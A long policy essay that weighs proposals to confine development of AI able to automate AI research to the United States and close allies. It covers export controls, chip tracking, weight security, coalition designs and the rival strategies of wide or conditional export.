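# Restricting the development of transformative AI to the United States and its close allies

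## What would be restricted, and to whom

The proposal would allow only a coalition of the United States and a small group of allies to develop AI systems able to automate AI research. It would exclude every other country, whether a rival such as China or a friendly or non-aligned country such as India, as well as non-state groups such as terrorist and criminal organisations. Some analysts and AI company leaders support the proposal or something close to it. The United States already enforces parts of it through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons.

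### Transformative AI and automated AI research

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted a name for the kind of AI it worried about. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined it roughly as future AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system counts if it changes the economy and the balance of power on that scale, however it works inside. Three years later, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The definition would also make a poor legal test, since nobody can measure an economic revolution before it has happened.

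The restriction therefore needs an earlier marker, and the proposed one is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, test and improve other AI systems with little human help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages. Researchers first think of ideas and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which involves writing code and assembling data. Next they run the experiments, often across many machines that need monitoring. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. An AI system can take over any part of this cycle, from proposing hypotheses to running the whole cycle as a team of artificial researchers.

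The proposal draws the line at research ability, rather than at bioweapons or hacking, because research ability can produce the other abilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems act as extra researchers and build AI systems that are better at research. Once such systems reach expert level, at running costs like today's, the chips of a single leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. An organisation with that workforce could use it to build a model that finds software flaws or designs a virus, even if it didn't already have one. A government that banned dangerous abilities one at a time would leave in place the means of producing them.

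The argument has gaps. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that progress in biology may depend on slow, noisy and expensive real-world experiments, so an AI that masters AI research might not quickly master work with pathogens. Some dangerous abilities have also arrived early. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and that it succeeded once in ten attempts. A restriction that applied only from automated AI research onward would probably permit that model.

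Automation is also a matter of degree, so the restriction would have to specify the level at which it begins to apply. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code, while people were still much better at choosing what to work on. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, was still urging policymakers to work out which automated research activities pose severe risks and where to set the thresholds.

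Regulators have so far used the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model as a proxy for its ability. Belfield (2025) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, which is too late to forbid the training. By 2024, on his account, 10<sup>26</sup> operations had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. The proxy works as long as more operations reliably mean more ability. But automated researchers would spend much of their time finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so just when the threshold mattered most, keeping it fixed would let through increasingly capable models.

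### What a developer needs, and what a government can withhold

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. Building one requires chips, research methods, skilled people, data, money and a lot of electricity. A developer that obtains the weights of an existing model, the numbers that make it up, can skip much of the work.

Chips are the easiest of these to withhold. They supply compute, the processing power for training and running models, and they are physical objects that very few firms know how to make. In Belfield's comparison with nuclear goods, each dual-use item controlled by the nuclear exporters' group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The quantities are also hard to hide. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips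 of the H100 class (Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote) and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. Governments can also withhold the machines that make the chips. China's chipmakers have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats that gap as one of the main reasons they cannot catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in the controls it recommends, but the dependence on a few suppliers is clear without relying on its account.

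Model weights are a file, so anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model. A government can forbid a company to publish or export weights and require it to protect them, but these restrictions work only if the weights stay secret. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of the five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, which is the level likely to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff. The top levels are meant to stop states. IFP's 2026 recommendations still include agreeing on security guidelines.

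Research methods leak even more easily, because they are described in papers and researchers carry them from job to job. Competitors can also gain some of the benefit of these methods from the finished product. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the same abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A government can outlaw the practice and help companies detect it. It can also forbid its citizens to work on certain projects abroad. This would presumably hurt a country that relies on foreign engineers much more than it would hurt China, whose laboratories have world-class talent, according to Anthropic.

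The United States has no comparable control over other countries' electricity. China has abundant, cheap power, and American companies want to build data centres in the Gulf states largely because those states offer energy and capital. IFP treats electricity as a domestic problem, something the United States needs enough of to keep its lead. The restriction therefore rests mainly on chips and the tools used to make them, and much less on guarding model weights.

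### Developing, holding and using

People often use "access to AI" to cover three activities that call for quite different controls. Developing a system means training it, which requires everything listed above. Holding a system means having a copy of its weights on one's own machines. This requires chips to run the model but no research staff, and the holder can remove the developer's safeguards. Using a system means sending requests over the internet to a model on somebody else's machines. The supplier can monitor users' activity, refuse particular requests and close accounts.

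In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the use of frontier models by telling Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. A restriction on development could be much narrower, barring a country from training frontier models but still letting it buy their services. Most countries are already in roughly that position. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that small and middle powers can realistically control where models run and what data those models handle, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

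Renting chips differs from renting a model because a company can use rented chips in a foreign data centre to train its own model, which makes it a developer. Anthropic cites press reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way, on American chips in Southeast Asia. It also notes that US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

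Automated AI research weakens all these boundaries. Anyone with enough chips and the weights of a system that can do AI research can use it to develop a successor. Paying customers can make some progress towards one without the weights, since Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use American models as tools in their own research. A coalition that wanted to restrict development would have to keep the weights of such systems under its control and decide which research tasks foreign customers may give them.

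### Who would be inside

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gave the fullest published description of the membership in December 2024. It proposed a small club that would certainly include the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies. The club would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates because their interests align less closely with Washington's, they have stronger ties to its adversaries, and they treat foreign policy more as a series of deals.

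Trust explains only part of this list. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are treaty allies, but so is Türkiye, a NATO member. The first three also have key roles in the AI supply chain, and a restriction that relies on chips needs them. By that standard, Carnegie's obvious omission is Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. France and Germany would be included, if at all, among the "other advanced democracies".

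Most allies, such as New Zealand, would be allowed to build frontier models but would lack the resources to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems, and that the cost of keeping up with the best models at least doubles each year and may rise as much as 3.5-fold. Belfield proposes a joint project in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train frontier models for its members. Without a project like this, the restriction would in practice confine development to a few American companies, while the allies supplied equipment and bought the results.

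### The rival strategies

Carnegie describes three strategies for American AI exports: control, diffusion and leverage. This club is a form of control, in which the United States keeps the most advanced chips and models within a small group of allies. Under diffusion, it spreads its technology abroad as fast as possible so that other countries build on it rather than on a Chinese alternative. Under leverage, it negotiates access country by country in exchange for concessions, such as tighter security at data centres or a break with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

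Carnegie admits that the groupings are crude, and actual proposals mix them. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter chip controls on China and a campaign to sell American AI to the rest of the world. In the terms used above, it favors both controlling development and spreading use, which are compatible.

Classifying strategies by what the United States might sell leaves out a fourth, in which it agrees with rivals, above all China, on limits that it would also accept itself. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Aaron Scher, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, goes further and proposes a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, modeled on Cold War arms control and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.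 *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes an intermediate position. It expects rival powers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and it calls for them, China included, to find common ground on keeping chips and weights away from terrorists.

All four approaches are meant to influence who has the technology. Other people would rather work on defences against its misuse, such as better cybersecurity and medical countermeasures. A government could combine these defences with any of the four approaches.

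### The position in late 2026

The strongest public models are American. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; Qi Ruifeng, 2026) observed that by early December the best Chinese model ranked twelfth, and almost all of the top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese models lead among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public American model, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind.

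The restriction would mean different things for different outsiders. China already has near-frontier models, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese laboratories against three leading American ones. Export controls cannot keep such a country out of the field, but they could give the coalition lead time, the period for which it holds a capability before others have it. For most other excluded states, the aim would be to prevent entry altogether, and the cost of development already does much to keep them out.

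Belfield doubts that any academic group, open-source group or start-up could pay for a frontier training run, and a terrorist cell certainly could not. Terrorists would instead get a powerful model by downloading it, stealing it or opening an account to use it. Restricting development would therefore affect them only indirectly, by changing what developers publish and how well they guard the rest. The most capable weights now free to download come from China, where the coalition has no power to stop their release.

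## The case for limiting development to the United States and close allies

Supporters of the restriction begin with forecasts about AI and end with advice to governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that he released in June 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for something similar, and other writers have designed institutions that rest on parts of the same reasoning. None of them numbers the steps, and not all of them accept every step, but put together the argument runs as follows:

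1. AI systems may automate AI research within a few years.
2. A state that has such systems while its rivals do not could gain decisive military and economic power.
3. Every further developer adds a chance that somebody misuses the technology, loses control of it or loses it to a thief.
4. Developers who compete closely have less room for caution.
5. The United States and its allies control the scarce inputs to AI development now, but will not control them for ever.
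6. They should therefore use that control, while it lasts, to keep development among themselves.

### The grounds for each premise

The first premise is only that automation may come soon. In *The Project*, one of the later essays, Aschenbrenner expected it to be under way by 2028 or 2029. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), thought that one or two more years of the existing trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A modest probability is enough for the argument, because alliances, export controls and secure data centres take years to build, and a government that waited for proof would start too late. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, take no position on how near such systems are, but they still want governments to start preparing now.

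Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a lead in AI could give a country decisive military power. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and that the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's military technology, which was 20 to 30 years more advanced and included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. He argues that automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could matter as much as the coalition's lead did. He thinks it might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them. Amodei says a country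 three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

These comparisons leave out manufacturing. The coalition of 1991 had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them, while a country with a two-year lead in AI would have better designs first but would still have to build what it designed. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building, and that an economy with automated labour might grow by tens of percent a year. If one economy grew at 30% a year and another of equal size at 3%, the first would be about ten times larger after a decade. He also mentions that sufficiently good hacking could shut down an opponent's forces without the need for factories.

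The most familiar danger of additional developers is misuse. Aschenbrenner gives the example of North Korea, which American intelligence believes has a national biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. He suspects that the main constraint is how much a small circle of top scientists can do, and that millions of artificial researchers would remove it. A developer with no hostile intent can also cause harm by training a system it cannot control. Belfield argues that governments with strict rules at home won't tolerate what he calls a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers with lax rules, because the damage from an unsafe system could cross borders. Every developer also holds model weights that somebody might steal. If each developer carries even a small independent chance of catastrophe each year, the total chance rises with every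 developer added.

The case for excluding friendly countries rests almost entirely on the claim that more developers mean more risk. Fear of a rival's military power gives Washington a reason to keep AI research systems from China or Russia, but little reason to keep them from India or Brazil, which it doesn't expect to fight. Advocates of excluding India and Brazil as well must show that another developer would add an unacceptable amount of risk even if it were careful and peaceful.

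The argument about caution is mostly that a lead gives a project time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines a leading project that discovers, halfway through automating its research, that it needs another six months to make sure it can control its systems. It could pause if it had a two-year lead, but if its lead were only two months, pausing would let a rival overtake it, so it would almost certainly carry on. Belfield also expects an allied project with a clear lead to spend more time on testing. Both assume that the leader would use its lead for safety, but it could equally well use it to get further ahead.

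The Carnegie Endowment reported in June 2026 that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. It called this lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition were holding back construction at home while China was mobilising to catch up. Belfield explains that control of chips is still effective while it lasts, because each generation becomes outdated too quickly for anyone to stockpile for long, and a developer who cannot buy the next one can no longer compete at the frontier. That works only as long as the coalition's chips keep improving faster than the ones excluded states can make for themselves.

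The recommendation also assumes that the coalition would use its advantage better than others would. Amodei and Aschenbrenner defend this assumption mainly by pointing to the alternative, in which a dictator with AI police and soldiers who never disobey might stay in power permanently, since no army could mutiny and no popular revolt could succeed. Aschenbrenner says that he doesn't know what the right values are and trusts democracies because they can correct their mistakes. Neither man treats democratic governments as inherently safe. Amodei, for instance, wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Others reject the strategy outright, including Tegmark, who argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it goes against America's own security interests.

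### What the coalition would guard

Amodei puts the supply chain first, proposing that coalition members share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries. He credits American export controls with much of the country's lead, and he supports two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tightening those controls. He also thinks AI is more like nuclear weapons than telecommunications equipment, and that it might matter more than nuclear weapons do. He objects to treating it as an ordinary export that a country should spread as widely as it can.

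Aschenbrenner was less confident about chips. In 2024 he thought that Nvidia's chips gave only two to three times more performance for the money than those China could already make. He also noted that in the previous decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China could make enough of its own chips, it might compensate by building more data centres. He worried more about the theft of research methods than the sale of chips. In *Lock Down the Labs* he estimates that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, whereas stealing American laboratories' methods would be worth as much as a cluster at least ten times larger. Theft looked easy because thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China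 within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

He most feared the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights. Because such a system can develop its own successors, China could use it to erase the American lead, even if it had been far behind. The United States would then have to rush through the most dangerous period with no time for safety. This is why he treated security as a safety measure as well as a way of winning.

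Aschenbrenner's remedy would turn AI companies into something like weapons laboratories. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, have less freedom to leave their jobs, and need others' approval to run code. This would slow research down, but Aschenbrenner argues that the country is better off working at 90% of its present speed and keeping the results to itself than working at full speed and letting everybody have them. No company wants to accept a 10% slowdown that its competitors avoid, so he expects the government to have to impose it. A security expert told him that even if companies made an all-out effort on their own, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority.

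In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner argues against building the largest data centres in the Gulf states, where rulers offer abundant power and money. A ruler could seize the machines or use his ability to seize them as leverage, and thieves could steal model weights more easily if they could get physically close to the hardware. But he would welcome more chip factories in Japan and South Korea. He compares a foreign chip factory to a foreign uranium deposit, and a foreign data centre to nuclear weapons that a country builds and stores abroad.

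Keeping the data centres in the United States would put heavy demands on its electricity supply. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of about 2030 to need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. He proposes to power it with natural gas from about 1,200 new wells, and to waive environmental rules and climate commitments that would prevent this. He would also allow clusters in close democratic allies, which would help only if those allies had spare power. The Carnegie Endowment found that some of them, including Australia and South Korea, had no major AI chip concentrations publicly known to be operating.

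Belfield's plans rely on chips, and he has worked out in more detail how a coalition could track them. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identity in a registry, which would need reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later chips could confirm their location by how long they took to answer a signal, or stop working unless the authorities kept renewing a digital permit. Advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so ordinary computing would be largely unaffected. Belfield says explicitly that his plans depend on computing power continuing to drive progress. They would be much less useful if developers found ways to train frontier models with far fewer chips or to spread training over many small sites.

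### One project or several companies

The claims about the number of developers and their caution apply to developers of any nationality. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still compete with one another if every foreign laboratory closed. A coalition that excluded China but did not limit this competition would address only part of the problem used to justify the restriction.

Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects the companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national project under government direction. He envisions contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing rather than outright nationalisation. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The allies would join through something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else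 unless both agreed. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would broaden the industrial base.

Belfield models his proposed allied partnership on the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led that programme, a private contractor ran it, and allies that paid more joined at higher tiers, with better access to the technology. The American allies he has in mind include the EU and Taiwan, so his membership is wider than Carnegie's. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting the other members, who could withdraw their money and resources if they objected strongly enough. Belfield compares this partnership with a purely private project and a purely American government one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy,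 second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate that has no consensus.

One of his arguments for including allies is that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack if several other governments had to know about it beforehand. His historical example, the Manhattan Project, suggests that such a partnership also carries risks for its members. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States denied them the bomb after the war. The United States, in turn, was exposed to espionage through its allies, since Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the project, was a British citizen.

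Amodei would leave the companies separate and regulate them. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block deployment of a model that failed. Blocking deployment may be a weak check on automated research, because a company can get most of the benefit of an AI researcher by using it internally. Amodei acknowledges that tougher measures might become necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

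Zelikow and colleagues instead want a coalition to find out what hostile governments and groups could do with the most advanced AI, and then develop countermeasures. Its work would include building models designed to do terrible harm, under precautions like those in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. The coalition would grow out of the partnership between the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, and would not automatically extend to the other Five Eyes countries. Private companies would supply most of the capability, and Zelikow and colleagues consider it vital that these companies keep competing.

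This is coalition defence, and it doesn't require a ban on development elsewhere. Zelikow and colleagues want independent tests before any company publishes frontier weights, and they think an agreement among the countries that supply AI hardware may be feasible. But they describe such measures as able to "mitigate proliferation, not prevent it", and they expect both governments and criminal networks to obtain some of what they want. They argue that if restrictions fail, the coalition will need its own advanced AI even more, to work out defences. Supporters of the restriction can use much of the paper's reasoning, but the paper does not endorse their position.

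### Permanent exclusion or conditional entry

A coalition can have fixed membership or admit new members, and the proposals differ in which they lean towards. Several of them take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, and it has elements of both. Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so no others can qualify. The treaty also controls trade in nuclear materials, but any country that accepts inspections may buy what it needs.

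Aschenbrenner follows the first pattern. He proposes an inner alliance of democracies that builds superintelligence and an outer group of states that shares the peaceful benefits. States in the outer group, which could include dictatorships, would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. In return, the alliance would promise not to use superintelligence against them. He describes no way for these states to join the inner alliance. Companies would build civilian products once the most dangerous period was over, and outsiders could buy them, but they would gain no right to develop superintelligence themselves.

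Aschenbrenner would make China a similar offer, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse because the gains from cheating would be too large. The Americans and Soviets could safely agree to cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have changed little. A secret AI programme would matter far more if a lead of a few months could decide everything. He would therefore have the United States first get far enough ahead that China had nothing to gain by cheating, and then promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

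Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follows the second pattern. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries whose rules and monitoring met an international standard. A country that failed could try again, and he points out that this would give China more of a chance to regain access than the existing export controls do. The nuclear comparison is imperfect here because reactor fuel is far from usable in a bomb, while the chips that run a model can also train one, so a country that met the standard could become a developer. Yet the later stages of his plan might cut off that access. Once the allied project was going well, chipmakers could give it preference or sell only to it for a period, leaving compliant countries outside the project without a supplier even though they were allowed to buy chips.

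Amodei first proposed his alliance in October 2024, calling it an "entente". The magazine Current Affairs mocked the proposal as a plan for good democracies to stop bad autocracies. In his 2026 essay, the coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards", and ideally end up including the whole world. India, which Carnegie's club leaves out, could plausibly qualify. China probably could not under its present government, because members would have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

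Open membership is also hard to reconcile with the claim that every further developer adds danger, because members get chips, the main thing a would-be developer lacks. If the coalition attracted most of the world, it would supply many more countries with the means to automate AI research. That could still be safe if the entry standards made each new member's projects very unlikely to go wrong, or if members agreed to build together. Amodei's essay doesn't make clear which of these he has in mind. Permanent exclusion avoids the problem, but it gives outsiders much less reason to cooperate, since good behaviour would never earn them membership.

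### The interests behind the argument

Amodei runs a company that would gain if its foreign competitors could not get chips. Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis when his essays appeared, as Lawfare noted at the time. The fund holds more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Such a fund profits if investors come to expect enormous spending on AI, whether or not any government adopts the restriction. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the coalition defence paper, used to run Google. Amodei thanks two of Schmidt's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for commenting on drafts of his essay, so the agreement between the essay and the paper is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

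The usual reply is that an argument should be judged on its premises, whoever makes it. That is true, and some of what Amodei asks for would burden Anthropic, including tests that could block its own products. But the reply is weaker when a premise depends on the speaker's word. Anyone can check how many companies make advanced chips, but outsiders rely largely on the AI companies to learn how close AI systems are to automating research and how advanced the unreleased ones already are. The urgency of the whole case depends on those last two points.

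## The case for exporting widely, on conditions, or preparing for misuse

Many opponents of the restriction don't want a treaty with China either. Some think the United States would gain more by selling its AI to nearly everyone. Others would keep American control of chips but use it to make buyers accept safety and security rules. A third group expects dangerous abilities to spread whatever Washington does, and wants governments to use the time before then to build defences. All three groups reject a closed circle of allies, but much of what they want to share is the use of AI. The restriction covers only its development, so parts of their proposals are compatible with it.

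### Selling to nearly everyone

The commercial argument is that refusing to sell works only if the buyer cannot get a similar product elsewhere. If a Chinese company can supply one, the American company loses the sale and its rival earns money to improve its product. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, thought history supported this view. He called export controls, "particularly on AI models themselves", a "losing recipe" for keeping American leadership, in a passage quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. The usual precedent is commercial satellites, where American controls may have helped foreign space industries grow and reduced the American share of the world market. Carnegie saw a possible parallel in Saudi Arabia, which faced restrictions on buying advanced American chips. The country was expanding its joint ventures with Chinese companies and had invested $400 million in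 Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer.

Advocates of wide export also want to sell early. A bank or ministry that has built its systems on one company's cloud services finds it expensive to move them, so the first seller tends to keep the customer. Industry sources told Carnegie that this was one reason for Microsoft's partnership with G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates. The opportunity to sell first may be short. Running a finished model may take fewer cutting-edge chips than training one, so China could offer attractive data centres abroad well before it could match American training clusters. A government that could get only remote access to American services might then prefer a Chinese data centre on its own soil.

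Ball also argues that AI systems carry "cultural, political and philosophical values". A developer decides how its model handles questions about Taiwan or human rights, and exporting the model spreads those decisions. The analysts Matthew Mittelsteadt and Keegan McBride want the United States to spread its governance standards along with its technology. The argument about values is strongest for models that an American company runs itself. A buyer who has the weights can retrain the model to give different answers, and a buyer of American chips can use them to run a censored model.

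Advocates of wide export often expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did. If it does, broad adoption would matter more than a short lead, so they think a restriction would lose sales for very little benefit.

American policy has moved towards wide export. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to apply to its American AI Exports Program. Each group had to offer a "full-stack" package of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications, without Chinese companies or technology, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Groups that are chosen may get government help with promotion, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible for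 the International Trade Administration, hoped for a global AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". His agency received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). By November the department had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "super intelligence". It chose 33 groups that month, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

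The programme works alongside export controls. In the same month, the department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and began requiring licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A large number of approved packages does not prove that the programme has achieved anything, because companies might have made those deals anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against approving such deals and argues that the government should treat the programme as economic statecraft, supporting exports that serve a foreign policy purpose.

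Supporters of the restriction reply that China could barely replace America as a supplier of advanced chips. Companies were warning that if America refused a reported plan to sell the Emirates hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next chips, China would offer the same deal. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, agreed with her interviewer on the 80,000 Hours podcast that China could not make the chips. Carnegie likewise noted that China's factories produced few usable advanced chips and that the country needed those itself.

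Some supporters are more worried about sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, comparing such sales to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race". David Feith, a former National Security Council official, also defended export controls as a way to preserve American advantages in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Most of the case for wide export concerns third countries, so few of its advocates would have to disagree.

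The reply that customers have no alternative suppliers is much weaker for models. In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says it performs within one percentage point of the leading American models and sells for about a fifth of the price, and argues that the United States is ceding ground to China because it fears open-source AI. A single score can hide large differences between models, but customers who cannot buy an American model clearly have an alternative.

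A coalition could therefore sell access to its models almost everywhere while keeping the largest training clusters at home, which is roughly what Amodei wants. This would preserve much of the commercial benefit of wide export, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted its own large data centre, which it could also use for training.

### Selling to those who accept conditions

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes using control of chips to bring countries into a common system of rules. The proposal is named after and inspired by "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations, which laid the foundation for institutions that promote civilian nuclear power while limiting nuclear weapons. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and prevent non-members from obtaining high-risk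 systems. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the controls on outsiders would stop a country with lax rules from undercutting the members.

The regulation would cover only risks of global catastrophe. Governments would monitor the largest cloud providers to identify who was developing frontier models, and those models would have to be tested for dangerous abilities. A model without such abilities would fall outside the agreement. A more dangerous one might need technical safeguards or tighter limits on its release. An international body would publish the standards, and each government would write them into its own law. Inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, and powerful members such as the United States would also use their own intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could lose its supply of frontier chips and software.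 O'Keefe thought countries would take this threat seriously because the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

The benefits could include subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and other support for local institutions, or cash. O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help design these benefits from the start. Some of these countries feel that similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that a country might collect chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Remote access to a model would avoid this risk.

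This part of O'Keefe's plan is compatible with the restriction. Aschenbrenner would also share peaceful benefits with states outside his inner alliance. But O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to follow the rules, and members that met the safety standards could develop frontier AI themselves.

O'Keefe acknowledges that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, that nuclear inspections took decades to develop, and that a government might police its companies strictly but its own military projects hardly at all. He also concedes that his plan will be seriously weaker if China builds an independent chip industry and does not join. His coalition might then have to negotiate the kind of agreement with rivals that it was supposed to make unnecessary. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn are more sceptical of the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation. In AI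 Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Conditions do not have to wait for a new international body. Carnegie places O'Keefe alongside Lennart Heim, an analyst at RAND, among those who would write them into export licences and individual deals for computing power. A buyer might have to:

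- protect model weights against theft, with both computer security and physical guards;
- report AI incidents and set up a national AI safety institute;
- keep a register of its advanced chips;
- require its data centres to identify their customers.

Heim and O'Keefe would generally apply such conditions only to the largest clusters, and only to prevent catastrophes. Officials might also ask a buyer to stop military exercises with China or admit American forces. Each extra demand gives the buyer another reason to refuse, and an American negotiator may give up a security condition to get a military base.

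A buyer will accept conditions on American chips as long as the deal still leaves it better off than its best alternative. Neither side knows exactly how much the United States can ask for, so Washington could give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, or ask for too much and lose the deal and perhaps the market. Buyers will accept fewer conditions as Chinese chips improve, which is a reason to bargain now. But a deal made now would set the terms before anyone knows whether automated AI research will make a large cluster far more valuable.

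The G42 deal shows that even a successful negotiation has drawbacks. G42 reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment, but Microsoft still complained about how long the licences took. Emirati sources told Carnegie that China's government cited the delays as proof of American arrogance. One industry source thought that deals or limits tailored to each country would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how far Washington trusted each government.

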